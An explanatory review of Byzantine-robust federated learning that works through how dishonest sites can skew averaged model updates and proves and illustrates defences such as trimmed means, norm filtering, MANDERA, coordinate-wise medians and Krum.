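# Defending federated learning against manipulated reports: order-based filtering and Byzantine-robust aggregation

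## What sites send to the server and what a dishonest site can change

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party (a hospital, a bank, a phone) trains the model on its own records and sends only numbers to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and set out its standard procedure. Google uses it in the Gboard phone keyboard, and companies and hospitals have proposed it for drug discovery, reinsurance and medical records, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

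The server never sees the records, so it cannot observe whether a site (also called a client, worker, agent or node in the literature) trained on them properly, or at all. A faulty or dishonest site can send any numbers. The defences fall into two families. Order-based filters sort the reports by size and discard or cap those at chosen ranks. Robust aggregation rules replace the server's averaging step with a calculation that limits the effect of a minority of false reports.

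### One round of federated averaging

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

Federated averaging spreads this work over rounds. At the start of a round the server picks some or all of the sites and sends them the current parameters. Each site runs ordinary training on its own data, often several passes through them in small batches. It then subtracts the parameters it received from the ones it ended with. The difference, a vector with one entry per parameter, is its update. (McMahan and colleagues have the site send its new parameters instead, which comes to the same thing.) The server takes a weighted mean of the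 updates and adds it to the old parameters, and the next round begins. If site *i* sends the update Δᵢ and holds mᵢ training examples, then

new parameters = old parameters + Σ pᵢΔᵢ, with pᵢ = mᵢ / Σ mⱼ.

These weights give every example the same influence, so some sites can have much more influence than others. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested defences on Fed-ISIC2019, a benchmark of skin images from six centres. The largest centre has 9,930 training images and therefore 53.4% of the weight; the smallest has 351 images and 1.9%.

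Averaging the parameters of separately trained models does not always yield a working model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. The common starting point that the server sends out each round is therefore essential. It also makes honest updates comparable, because they are all corrections to the same model. McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the problems of deployed systems but left them outside the scope of their work.

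### The other numbers, and which of them the server can check

Along with its update, a site often reports its sample count mᵢ, which sets its weight in the mean, and its loss, which can help engineers choose between candidate models and can also influence the aggregation weights. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), the server uses the losses that sites report. As a first precaution, the server can discard outliers, especially abnormally low losses, because a method that favours low losses gives more weight to any site that claims one.

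A discrepancy measures how far a site's data, estimate or update lies from a reference, such as the current model or the other sites' average. A server can sort sites by discrepancy and leave out the farthest. Calibration scores are used in conformal prediction, which gives each prediction a set of answers large enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The server sets the size of these sets using the model's errors on data outside the training set, which the sites hold. In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026), each site sends a vector that summarises its scores. For each site, the server adds up the distances from its vector to the vectors farthest from it, then drops the sites with the highest totals.

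The server can verify some of this. It can compute an update's length, its distance from every other update, the angle between any two updates, and the rank of each entry among the corresponding entries from other sites. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a system for robust aggregation of encrypted updates, supports distances, angles and sorting because so many robust rules consist almost entirely of these operations. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) describes a further check, in which a server with some data of its own adds a single update to the current model and sees whether accuracy falls. The paper notes that standard federated averaging includes neither this check nor a comparison of distances.

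The server cannot verify a stated loss or sample count by calculation. For example, it cannot confirm that a centre reporting 9,930 images really has that many. It can only check whether the claim is unusual compared with other sites' claims. A site cannot misstate a discrepancy that the server computes from vectors it has received, as in the conformal scheme above. If the site computes the discrepancy from private data, the server has only the site's word for it.

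The server can calculate exactly how far a site's update is from the others, but that distance doesn't show how the site produced the update. A site that invents an update close to everyone else's still gets a small distance. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) treats the uploaded updates as the server's only information for telling honest sites from dishonest ones. Some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates, so the server can't measure any single one.

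### Why one false report can move a mean anywhere

In an example with five equally weighted sites and a one-parameter model, four honest sites send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which add up to 4.0. To make the mean −10, the fifth site sends −54, and the server computes (4.0 − 54)/5 = −10. For any other target T, the fifth site sends 5T − 4. In a model with millions of parameters, it repeats this calculation for each parameter.

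Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove the general case in one line. Suppose the server computes Σ λᵢVᵢ from the sites' vectors Vᵢ with any fixed non-zero weights λᵢ. The last site can make the result equal any vector U by sending

Vₙ = U/λₙ − Σ (λᵢ/λₙ)Vᵢ, the sum running over the other sites.

No choice of weights helps unless the server gives the dishonest site a weight of zero, and it would have to know which site is dishonest to do that.

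The formula assumes the dishonest site knows what the others sent. Without that knowledge it cannot hit a target exactly, but it can still make the mean useless. A report of −54,000 pulls the example's average below −10,000, even if the honest reports change slightly. If the fifth site held half the total weight, a report of −21 would have the same effect as −54, so a site that overstates its sample count can reach the same target with a less conspicuous update.

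The k-th smallest of a set of reports is its k-th order statistic, and the median is the middle one. In order, the five reports above are −54, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so their median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the −54 were minus a billion or plus a billion. Blanchard and colleagues recall that if f of n numbers are false and n is greater than 2f, the median always lies between two honest values. For example, with two false reports out of five, the three lowest must include an honest one, and so must the three highest, and the median belongs to both groups.

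If f false reports join a list of honest ones, an honest value that ranked third can end up anywhere from third to (3 + f)-th. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this kind of shift to bound the damage to a sorted list of reports. But updates are vectors, which have no natural order from smallest to largest, so the aggregation rules need more than a single sort.

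### The Byzantine model

Blanchard and colleagues assume the same opponent as most of this literature. Of n sites, f are Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything, and the server does not know which they are. The name comes from a 1982 allegory by Lamport and colleagues, in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. A traitor can tell different generals different things, and without signed messages, more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal. In a federation, each site sends one report to a single server, so a dishonest site cannot tell different recipients different things, and a different threshold applies.

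Authors differ on how much the Byzantine sites know. Blanchard and colleagues assume that these sites know everything, including the server's rule and the honest sites' vectors, and can cooperate, but cannot tamper with the server. The model in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) also lets them collude and adapt to what they have seen, but they cannot pose as another site or listen in on honest ones. A guarantee against the first kind of attacker also covers the second, but not vice versa.

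The server has to choose how many Byzantine sites to defend against (the assumed f) without knowing how many there are. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed f is below the true number, and many rules discard reports from honest sites if it is too high.

Robust rules usually require at least an honest majority, meaning that the number of malicious sites, f, is less than half the total, n (f < n/2). *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) states that no rule can tolerate a larger share. This is because if two sites report values near 1 and two report values near −1, a server with no data of its own cannot tell which pair to trust. In an experiment on handwritten digits in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), two robust rules worked with up to 40% of sites malicious, and one of them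 broke down at 50%.

The breakdown point of a rule is the share of Byzantine sites at which its error can no longer be bounded. It is zero for the mean and one half for the median of single numbers. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) extends the idea to vectors. While the Byzantine share δ is below the breakdown point, the expected squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean must be at most cδρ², where ρ² measures how far honest updates spread and c is a constant that depends on the rule. If the honest updates are identical, ρ is zero and the rule must recover their mean exactly. As they spread further apart, the bound allows false updates to shift the output more.

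Honest sites' data can differ because one phone's owner types in a different style from another's, or because one hospital sees older patients. These differences are called heterogeneity. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that a server can confuse a false gradient with an honest one from a site with unusual data. In an experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), each of ten honest sites held images of only one digit, and the Byzantine sites used a simple attack, sending updates with the sign reversed. Training broke down before the Byzantine sites made up a quarter of all sites, although earlier theory had put the breakdown point at one half.

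### Faults, sabotage and backdoors

The Byzantine model covers faulty reports whatever the motive behind them. Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, list Byzantine failure beside milder failures (a machine crashes, omits a reply, or answers too early or too late) and note that it may come from malice or a temporary malfunction. For hospitals, Malkani lists hardware faults, miscalibrated imaging equipment, label-coding errors and compromised machines. Avent and colleagues describe a preprocessing bug that inverts the pixels of every image at a site, which the server cannot detect directly. They expect such accidents to be more common than attacks and generally less harmful. That seems right, since a bug is not designed to get round the server's rule. A defence that holds against every possible vector a site could send also covers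 the bug. It also covers an attacker who only tampers with a site's training data, because the tampering reaches the server through the site's update.

*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) also lists sites whose data legitimately follow a different distribution as a cause of defective updates. Calling such an update defective is questionable, because it may carry the only information the federation has about a rare group of patients. Filtering it out would then make the model worse for them.

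Some attackers also aim to degrade the whole model, so that it gets everything wrong or never settles. Others plant a backdoor, which changes the output only for chosen inputs. Avent and colleagues give the example of a model that labels green cars as birds. Bhagoji and colleagues built a backdoor attack on a model that classifies pictures of clothing, using ten sites, one of them malicious. The malicious site, which could not see the other sites' updates, trained for one particular sandal to be classified as a sneaker. It then multiplied its update by ten to cancel the division by ten in the server's mean. After the third round, the shared model gave the sandal the wrong label with high confidence, while its accuracy on other pictures remained good.

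The discussion below covers degradation. Backdoors are a different problem because an aggregation rule can keep the combined update close to the mean of the honest sites' updates and still let through a small shift that changes a few chosen outputs.

### A few hospitals or a million phones

Avent and colleagues divide federations into two types. A cross-silo federation joins institutions, typically 2 to 100 of them, which the server can identify individually and which take part in most rounds. A cross-device federation uses phones or similar devices, in principle up to ten billion. The server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for a round, cannot address them individually, and will probably never sample the same one twice in a training run. Training a model may take 500 to 10,000 rounds.

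An attacker who controls one site may be insignificant among devices but very powerful among institutions. Blanchard's proof shows that one site can set the mean however many sites there are, but the size of the report needed grows with the number of sites. Among 5,000 equally weighted phones, moving the mean by 1 takes a report about 5,000 units out of line. Even a crude cap on the length of reports therefore reduces the phone to a tiny share of the result, and the rounds that follow are honest. Among five hospitals, the same shift takes 5 units, and the attacker can repeat it every round. Phones carry another risk, because one attacker may enrol many fake ones and so raise f, the number of dishonest sites, at will.

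The requirement that fewer than half the sites be Byzantine (f < n/2) also allows very few Byzantine sites when there are few sites in total. The seven healthcare datasets in FLamby, the benchmark collection that Malkani draws on, have between two and six sites each. With two sites, the requirement allows no Byzantine site, and with three or four it allows one. When the server weights sites by how much data they have, an honest majority of sites can still hold a minority of the weight. In Fed-ISIC2019, this would happen if the largest of the six centres were dishonest and the other five were honest.

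### Three kinds of evidence

A proof covers every attack that its assumptions permit, including attacks nobody has thought of, but it applies only where those assumptions hold. The convergence result of Blanchard and colleagues for their own rule, for example, treats honest updates as independent draws from a single distribution, and hospitals with different patients do not produce such updates. Experiments can use real data from unequal sites, but they cover only the attacks that the experimenters tried. A rule that survives reversed signs may fail against an update designed to defeat it. Avent and colleagues cite work by Fang and co-authors in which several defences backed by proofs did little against attacks on federated learning. Observation of working systems covers real sites with real motives, but only the attacks that somebody noticed. A site that shades its reports slightly in every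 round may leave no trace in the operator's records, so a federation with no known incidents could be honest or could be unable to detect dishonesty.

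## Proofs about filtering reports by rank

A server can limit the damage from false reports without knowing which ones are false. It needs an upper bound on the number of false reports, and it must drop at least that many reports from the end of the sorted list where false ones could do harm.

### Trimming a list of numbers

Suppose n sites each report one number and at most b of the reports are false. The server computes the trimmed mean by dropping the b largest and b smallest reports and averaging the rest, which requires n to be greater than 2b.

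Every surviving report lies between the smallest and the largest honest report. If a false report is larger than every honest one, only other false reports can rank above it. There are at most b − 1 of those, so it is among the b largest and the server drops it. The same argument applies to a false report smaller than every honest one. A false report inside the honest range can still survive, and the server may drop honest reports while keeping it.

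For example, seven sites report discrepancies and two of them lie. The honest reports are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, with a mean of 1.02.

| The two false reports | Plain mean | Two largest dropped | Two dropped at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 12 | 3.73 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

When the liars send 9 and 12, trimming both ends removes these two numbers along with 0.8 and 0.9, and leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, whose mean is 1.13. When they send two zeros, it leaves 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, whose mean is 0.90. Raising one report while the others stay fixed never lowers the trimmed mean, so it is highest when both liars send very high numbers and lowest when both send very low ones. The trimmed mean therefore stays between 0.90 and 1.13 whatever they send.

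A general error bound follows from the same reasoning. Let s be the largest distance between an honest report and the honest mean. The honest reports' deviations from their own mean add up to zero. Trimming takes at most 2b honest deviations out of that sum and lets in at most b false ones, none of them larger than s. Dividing by the n − 2b survivors gives

|trimmed mean − honest mean| ≤ 3bs / (n − 2b).

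In the example s is 0.28, so the bound is 0.56, while the actual error never exceeds 0.12. The bound is no use here because every report left after filtering is within 0.28 of the honest mean, so their average is too. The formula gives a bound below s only when b is less than a fifth of n. With 100 sites and b = 5, it guarantees an error of at most s/6.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, prove a version that separates honest differences from chance. Each honest report equals a common target, plus an offset of at most D that belongs to the site, plus noise. The noise is at most U at any one site and at most V when averaged over the n_H honest sites. Then

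|trimmed mean − target| ≤ n_H(D + V) / (n − 2b) + 3b(D + U) / (n − 2b).

Adding honest sites makes V smaller because their noise averages out, but it does not reduce U, which describes the noisiest single site and falls only when each site holds more data. So if a fixed share of sites send manipulated reports, some error remains no matter how many sites are recruited.

A false report inside the honest range can do real harm when the honest reports are far apart. In Wu and Shi's example, one of three sites is dishonest, and the server trims the highest and lowest reports. If the dishonest site reports a number between the two honest ones, the server drops both honest reports and keeps the false one. The honest reports are gradients of a one-parameter model. They can differ even if the same parameter is right for both sites, because one site's loss may curve more sharply than the other's. With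 curvatures of 1 and 3 and a model that is 0.1 away from the right value, the gradients are about 0.1 and 0.3, and the dishonest site can pick any value in between.

To fix this, Wu and Shi have each site divide its gradient by its own curvature and subtract the result from the current parameter. Both honest sites then report estimates of the same correct value, and the remaining gap is on the order of the error squared. In their simulations, this calibration gave lower errors than plain gradient steps in all four settings. Part of the benefit may come from taking larger steps, because in one setting uncalibrated steps four times as long did slightly better than calibrated ones (an error of 0.176 against 0.183).

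### Filters that drop only one end

A one-sided filter that drops only the largest reports prevents attackers from inflating the mean but not from deflating it. If the two false reports are 9 and 12, dropping the two largest reports removes only the false ones and recovers the honest mean of 1.02 exactly. If both false reports are 0, the filter removes the honest reports 1.1 and 1.3 and keeps the false ones. The resulting mean, 0.54, is farther from 1.02 than the unfiltered mean.

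A filter that removes the largest reports is right when the server gives more influence to sites that report larger numbers, as when a site inflates its sample count. If the server instead gives more influence to sites that report smaller numbers, the same filter removes honest sites and keeps the dishonest ones.

Discrepancies in federated causal inference are of the latter kind. Several hospitals estimate a treatment's effect on the patients of one of them, the target site, without pooling their records. The other hospitals' patients may differ from the target's, so using their results can introduce bias. Some methods therefore measure how far each hospital's estimate lies from the target's own, and give little or no weight to hospitals with a large discrepancy. This limits the bias from hospitals with very different patients while still gaining precision from those with similar patients.

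These methods were designed for sites that differ but report honestly. A hospital that reports its own discrepancy can claim zero and receive full weight. If the target site calculates the discrepancy instead, a dishonest hospital can send an estimate just close enough to keep its weight. Wu and Shi note that related methods for statistical inference across dissimilar sites also assume that every site follows the protocol.

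### Dropping the longest gradients

A server can sort vectors by their length. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression*, propose norm filtering, which later papers call comparative gradient elimination. In each round, the server

1. sends the current parameters w to all n sites and receives a gradient from each;
2. sorts the gradients by length and drops the f longest, where f is the number of Byzantine sites it defends against;
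3. adds up the other n − f gradients and moves w a small step in the opposite direction, keeping it within a fixed region.

Dropping only the longest gradients is enough here, because a very long false gradient could move the model anywhere, while one of length zero contributes nothing.

A false gradient that survives the filter is no longer than the longest honest gradient. The server has dropped f gradients at least as long as the survivor. At most f gradients are false, including the survivor, so at most f − 1 of the dropped gradients are false. At least one dropped gradient is therefore honest and at least as long as the survivor.

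That limit helps only if honest gradients are short when the model is nearly right. Gupta and Vaidya assume that every honest site's cost (its loss on its own data) is convex and that all these costs are lowest at the same parameters w*. Honest gradients are therefore zero at w*. Two constants, μ and γ, bound how fast they grow with the distance r between w and w*. No honest gradient is longer than μr. The average gradient of any n − 2f honest sites has a component of at least γr in the direction from w* to w, so a step against it brings the model closer to w*.

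The tolerated share of Byzantine sites follows from comparing the two sides. Among the n − f survivors, at least n − 2f are honest, and together they pull the model towards w* with a strength of at least (n − 2f)γr. Any further honest survivors cannot pull away from w*, because their costs are convex and lowest there. At most f false survivors can each pull away with a strength of at most μr. The honest side wins if (n − 2f)γ > fμ, which is the same as

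f/n < 1 / (2 + μ/γ).

With suitable step sizes, w then converges to w*. Since μ is at least γ, the guarantee always requires fewer than a third of the sites to be Byzantine, and often far fewer. Gupta and Vaidya prove the same limit for late reports, provided the delays are bounded and the server uses each late site's previous gradient.

Norm filtering requires little computation. The server calculates the length of each of the n vectors, which have d entries each, and sorts the lengths. It doesn't need to compare one site's vector with another's, and the total time is of order n(d + log n).

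Gupta and Vaidya demonstrate the filter on six sites that fit a model with two parameters. Each site holds one data point, and it takes any two of the points to determine both parameters. They calculate that μ is at most 1 and γ at least 0.258, so the filter tolerates a dishonest share of at least 0.170, just above one site in six. The dishonest site, which knows w*, sends a gradient pointing exactly the wrong way, with the same length as the second-longest honest gradient, so the server drops the longest honest gradient and keeps the false one. The model still converged to w*, whichever site was dishonest.

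### Why a permitted length can still hide a wrong direction

The filter screens gradients only by length, so a false gradient of ordinary length can pass whatever its direction. The honest gradients have to outweigh it, and they may be too weak to do so if one honest site's cost function is much steeper than the others'.

In an example with five sites, a one-parameter model starts at distance 1 above w*. Three honest sites have gradients of 0.1, a fourth honest site has a gradient of 1, and the dishonest site sends −0.99. The server drops the longest gradient, which is the honest 1. The others add up to 0.3 − 0.99 = −0.69, so the model moves away from w*. At the new position the honest gradients are larger in the same proportions, so the dishonest site can repeat the attack until the model reaches the edge of its permitted region. This failure is consistent with the formula, which allows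 a Byzantine share of only 1/12 when μ = 1 and γ = 0.1, while the share here is 1/5.

Gupta and Vaidya's second filter, norm-cap filtering, keeps the f longest gradients but shortens them to the length of the longest one that norm filtering would have kept. In the five-site example, the server shortens the honest 1 to 0.99, and the sum becomes 0.3 + 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.3. The model now moves towards w*. For this filter they state a weaker requirement,

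f/n < 1 / (2 + μ/γ − γ/μ),

which allows up to half the sites to be Byzantine when μ = γ. That case is a very easy one, because each honest site could then find w* on its own. In their six-site example, the tolerated share rises only from about 0.170 to 0.178. The paper defers the proof of this result to a later revision, so the bound for norm filtering rests on firmer ground.

### Noisy gradients and whole updates

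In practice, sites calculate gradients on small random batches of data, and these noisy gradients are not zero at w*. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Machine Learning using D-SGD and Norm-Based Comparative Gradient Elimination* (Gupta, Liu and Vaidya, 2020) analyses the same filter for sites that draw their data from one distribution. The filter tolerates f/n below λ/(2λ + μ), where λ is the smallest curvature of the expected loss. This limit has the same form as before, but the model converges only to a neighbourhood of w* whose size depends on the variance of the honest gradients.

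Gupta and colleagues also trained a digit-recognition network with 431,080 parameters on 40 simulated sites, eight of them faulty. The faulty sites either reversed their gradients or trained on wrong labels, with each digit y relabeled as 9 − y. Norm filtering did about as well as the trimmed mean, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients) and multi-Krum, a variant of the rule by Blanchard and colleagues. Norm filtering was also the fastest, at 0.57 seconds per round in the tests with wrong labels. The trimmed mean took 0.90 seconds, multi-Krum 2.23 and the geometric median 2.47.

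The reversed gradients are a weak test of the filter. They are as long as the gradients that the faulty sites would have sent honestly, so sorting by length does not distinguish them. When all sites hold similar data, 32 honest gradients outweigh eight reversed ones even in an unfiltered sum. The network's loss is also not convex, so the good results suggest that the filter works outside the theorem's assumptions but do not test the theorem itself.

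In federated averaging, comparative elimination sorts the sites by the distance between the parameters they return and the server's current estimate, then drops the f farthest. This distance is the length of the site's update, so comparative elimination is norm filtering applied to updates and takes the same amount of computation. As with norm filtering, any false update that survives is at most as long as some honest update.

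Honest updates also become short near w* if w* minimizes every honest cost. Suppose a site takes T steps using exact gradients and a step size η of at most 1/μ. No step takes it farther from w*, and no step is longer than ημr, so its whole update is at most Tημr long. As with single gradients, random batches add noise that does not disappear at w*. A false update of permitted length can also point in the wrong direction, and more local steps allow it to be longer, because the honest updates that set the limit are longer.

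### What honest sites must have in common

All of these guarantees depend on honest sites agreeing on the best parameters. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, define the general condition, called 2f-redundancy. It holds if, for any n − f sites, the parameters that minimise their combined cost stay the same when up to f of those sites are left out. For linear regression without noise, this means the data from any n − 2f honest sites are enough to determine w*.

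The number 2f counts up to f sites that may send nothing of value and another f honest sites that the server may ignore because it cannot tell which are which. The remaining n − 2f sites must then contain everything the server needs. Earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues proved that a server can recover the exact minimum of the honest sites' combined cost if and only if this condition holds.

An example with three sites shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose the sites report costs (w + a)², w² and (w − a)², and one site is dishonest. The honest sites' combined cost is minimized at w = −a/2 if the third site is dishonest, and at w = a/2 if the first is. The server receives identical reports in both cases, so any fixed rule is wrong by at least a/2 in one of them. Wu and Shi use the same arrangement to show that a server cannot in general recover even the mean of honest sites' exact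 estimates.

Without redundancy, a server can still achieve a weaker guarantee. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021), Su and Vaidya showed that for one-parameter models it can minimise a weighted average of the honest sites' costs, in which at most f of the honest sites have zero weight.

Liu and colleagues say that exact redundancy holds when all sites draw from the same distribution, but that they rarely do in practice. They therefore define (2f, ε)-redundancy, which allows the best parameters to move by up to ε when the server leaves out sites. No deterministic method can guarantee an error of at most ε unless the honest sites' cost functions satisfy this condition. When they do, a method exists with an error of at most 2ε.

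In that method, every site sends its entire cost function. For each group of n − f sites, the server finds the best parameters and measures how far they lie from the best parameters of every subgroup of n − 2f. It then uses the group with the smallest worst-case distance. At least one group is entirely honest and has a worst-case distance of at most ε, so the chosen group does too. The chosen group also shares at least n − 2f sites with that honest group, so the two groups' best parameters must be close to each other. The number of groups makes the method impractical. With 20 sites and f = 4, there are 4,845 groups with 1,820 subgroups each, or about 8.8 million comparisons.

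Norm filtering is practical but has a looser guarantee. Let γ now be the smallest curvature of the average cost of any n − f honest sites. Liu and colleagues prove that if α = 1 − (f/n)(1 + 2μ/γ) is positive, the final distance from the honest minimum is at most

(4μf / αγ) ε.

With 40 sites, f = 2 and μ/γ = 2, the upper limit on the error is about 21ε. With 400 sites and the same share of Byzantine sites, it rises to about 213ε, because the formula depends on the number of Byzantine sites and not just their share. Actual errors may be much smaller. But for hospitals whose best models differ noticeably, a limit of 21 times the difference may be too loose to be useful in practice.

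### Ranking every coordinate

An update's length reduces thousands of entries to one number, which a few large entries can dominate. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *MANDERA*, found that the entries of real gradients ranged in scale from 10⁻⁴ to 10³. In their method, also called MANDERA, the server ranks the sites' entries for each parameter from largest to smallest, so that every entry counts equally. In their network for classifying pictures of clothing, each site receives 29,132 ranks, one for each parameter.

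The server represents each site as a point whose coordinates are the mean and standard deviation of its ranks. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the points into two groups. The server treats the larger group as honest and averages the original gradients of its members. It has to assume that most sites are honest, but it does not need to assume a value of f.

Both coordinates, the mean and the spread of a site's ranks, are necessary. If a dishonest site adds a lot of random noise to the honest mean, its entries often rank near the top or the bottom. These extremes balance out, so its mean rank is (n + 1)/2, the same as an honest site's, but its ranks are more spread out. If it instead shifts every entry slightly downwards, its mean rank changes.

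Zhu and colleagues prove that the probability of sorting all sites correctly approaches one as the batch size and the number of parameters grow. They assume that honest sites draw their data from the same distribution, that the entries of an honest gradient are independent, and that the clustering algorithm starts from a suitable position. To check independence, they tested 100,000 random pairs of entries and found almost no correlation.

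Some attacks escape detection even under these assumptions. Random noise goes undetected if the attacker matches its variance to that of honest gradients. Sites that reverse the sign of the honest mean can escape if exactly half of the mean's entries are positive and a further equation holds. Zhu and colleagues consider these conditions unlikely to be met, which is reasonable if the attacker ignores the defence, but an attacker who knows the rule can try to meet them.

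An attacker can also evade the method more simply, because ranks ignore size but the server averages the original values. Suppose one of 100 sites sends an honest gradient with ten of its 29,132 entries replaced by a billion. Each replacement changes a rank by at most 99, so the site's mean rank moves by at most about 0.03. If the entries are independent, the mean ranks of honest sites vary by about 0.17 by chance. The altered site's ranks therefore look normal, and if it lands in the larger group, it ruins the average in ten coordinates. The convergence proof does not rule this out, because the effect of ten altered entries on the mean rank vanishes as the number of parameters goes to infinity. The server could prevent this attack by also trimming the extreme values of each entry.

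Zhu and colleagues tested MANDERA against noise, reversed signs, a shifted mean and an attack that makes the gradients cancel out. They used 100 sites, of which 5 to 30 were malicious. On handwritten digits, accuracy stayed between 98.35% and 98.51%, compared with 98.45% without an attack. MANDERA took 643 milliseconds per round, about half as long as Krum, while the trimmed mean took 4 milliseconds. MANDERA sometimes excluded honest sites when a few malicious ones reversed the signs of their gradients. K-means always returns two groups, so the server will exclude some sites even when all of them are honest.

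Zhu and colleagues tested sites with different data by giving each site the digits of about five writers. Accuracy under attack was between 97.64% and 98.23%, compared with 98.12% without an attack. Differences in handwriting are mild compared with those between sites that each hold a single digit, or between hospitals with different patients. If a minority of honest sites have data of their own kind, their ranks can form a separate cluster, and the server then discards their reports as malicious.

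## Proofs about combining model updates: median, trimmed mean, Krum and their successors

A server can apply the median or the trimmed mean to model updates one entry at a time. With n sites and d parameters, it sorts d lists of n numbers, one list per parameter. Other rules compare whole updates, either by measuring the distances between them or by looking for a central point among them.

### The median and trimmed mean of each entry

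The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each list. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f smallest and f largest values in each list and averages the other n − 2f. Both rules need an honest majority, or at least 2f + 1 sites. Both also take little computation. According to *Fixing by Mixing*, the work grows in proportion to dn for the median and dn log n for the trimmed mean.

Suppose five sites send updates to a model with two parameters, and site E is dishonest.

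| Site | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 1 |
| E (false) | −20 | 20 |

The honest mean is (3, 3), but the plain mean of all five updates is (−1.6, 6.4). Sorted, the first entries are −20, 0, 2, 3 and 7, and the second entries are 1, 3, 4, 4 and 20. The coordinate-wise median is (2, 4), which no site sent. Trimming one value from each end leaves 0, 2 and 3 for the first entry and 3, 4 and 4 for the second, so the trimmed mean is (1.67, 3.67). The median lies 1.4 from the honest mean, the trimmed mean 1.5 and the plain mean 5.7. Trimming also removes both entries from site D, which is honest but unusual.

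### How accurate a model the two rules allow

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how close training with these rules comes to the best possible parameters. In their setting, each of n sites holds m examples, a share δ of the sites is Byzantine, and the honest sites draw all their examples independently from the same distribution. The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. They prove that with the trimmed mean, the distance from the best parameters is at most of the order of

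δ/√m + 1/√(nm).

With the median there is a third term, 1/m. These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters.

The first term is the error caused by Byzantine sites. An honest site's gradient is an average over m examples, so it misses the true gradient by about 1/√m. False gradients within that spread can go undetected, and their effect is proportional to their share δ. The second term is the ordinary sampling error of nm examples. The third arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, although the averages that sites report become less skewed as m grows.

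With 100 sites, ten of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples per site, the first two terms are 0.001 each and the third, the median's extra term, is 0.0001. With 25 examples per site, the first two are 0.02 each and the third is the largest at 0.04.

Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve an error of lower order than δ/√m + 1/√(nm). The trimmed mean therefore achieves the best possible order, and so does the median when each site has at least about as many examples as there are sites. For the trimmed mean, the server must trim at least a share δ at each end, and extreme gradient values must be very rare. The median is less demanding because the server doesn't need to know δ and the gradients need only have limited skewness.

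These results depend on the assumption that all sites draw their data from a single distribution. Under that assumption, honest gradients come closer together as sites collect more data, which limits how far false ones can shift the combined update. Two hospitals with different kinds of patients would send different gradients even if each had a million records.

The number of parameters also limits these results. The theorem for the median requires far more sites than parameters. If 10% of the sites are Byzantine and the logarithm in the condition equals 14, a model with only ten parameters needs more than 900 sites. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Neither theorem guarantees much for a neural network with millions of parameters.

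The rules can still work where the theorems do not apply. In one of Yin and colleagues' experiments, 40 sites trained a digit classifier with several thousand parameters, and two of them relabelled each digit y as 9 − y. Accuracy was 76.8% with the plain mean, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean, compared with 88.0% with the plain mean and no attack.

For non-convex losses, Yin and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small. They also analyse a single-round version, in which each site trains to completion and the server takes the median of the resulting parameters. They prove that its error is of the same order as the repeated median's, but only for quadratic losses.

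### Krum: the update closest to its neighbours

A server can also look for an update that lies close to the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two dishonest sites can defeat the obvious method, which is to choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One site sends a distant update that pulls the mean of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other sends that mean, which always has the smallest sum.

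For example, suppose five honest sites each send 1 and two colluding sites send 601 and 101. The mean is 101. The squared distances from an honest update to the others add up to 600² + 100² = 370,000, while those from 101 add up to 5 × 100² + 500² = 300,000, so the server chooses 101.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore leave the remote updates out of the total. Their rule is called Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. The server

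1. computes the squared distance between every two updates;
2. gives each update a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours;
3. returns the update with the lowest score.

In the example with seven sites, each update has three neighbours. An honest update scores zero, and the false 101 scores 30,000.

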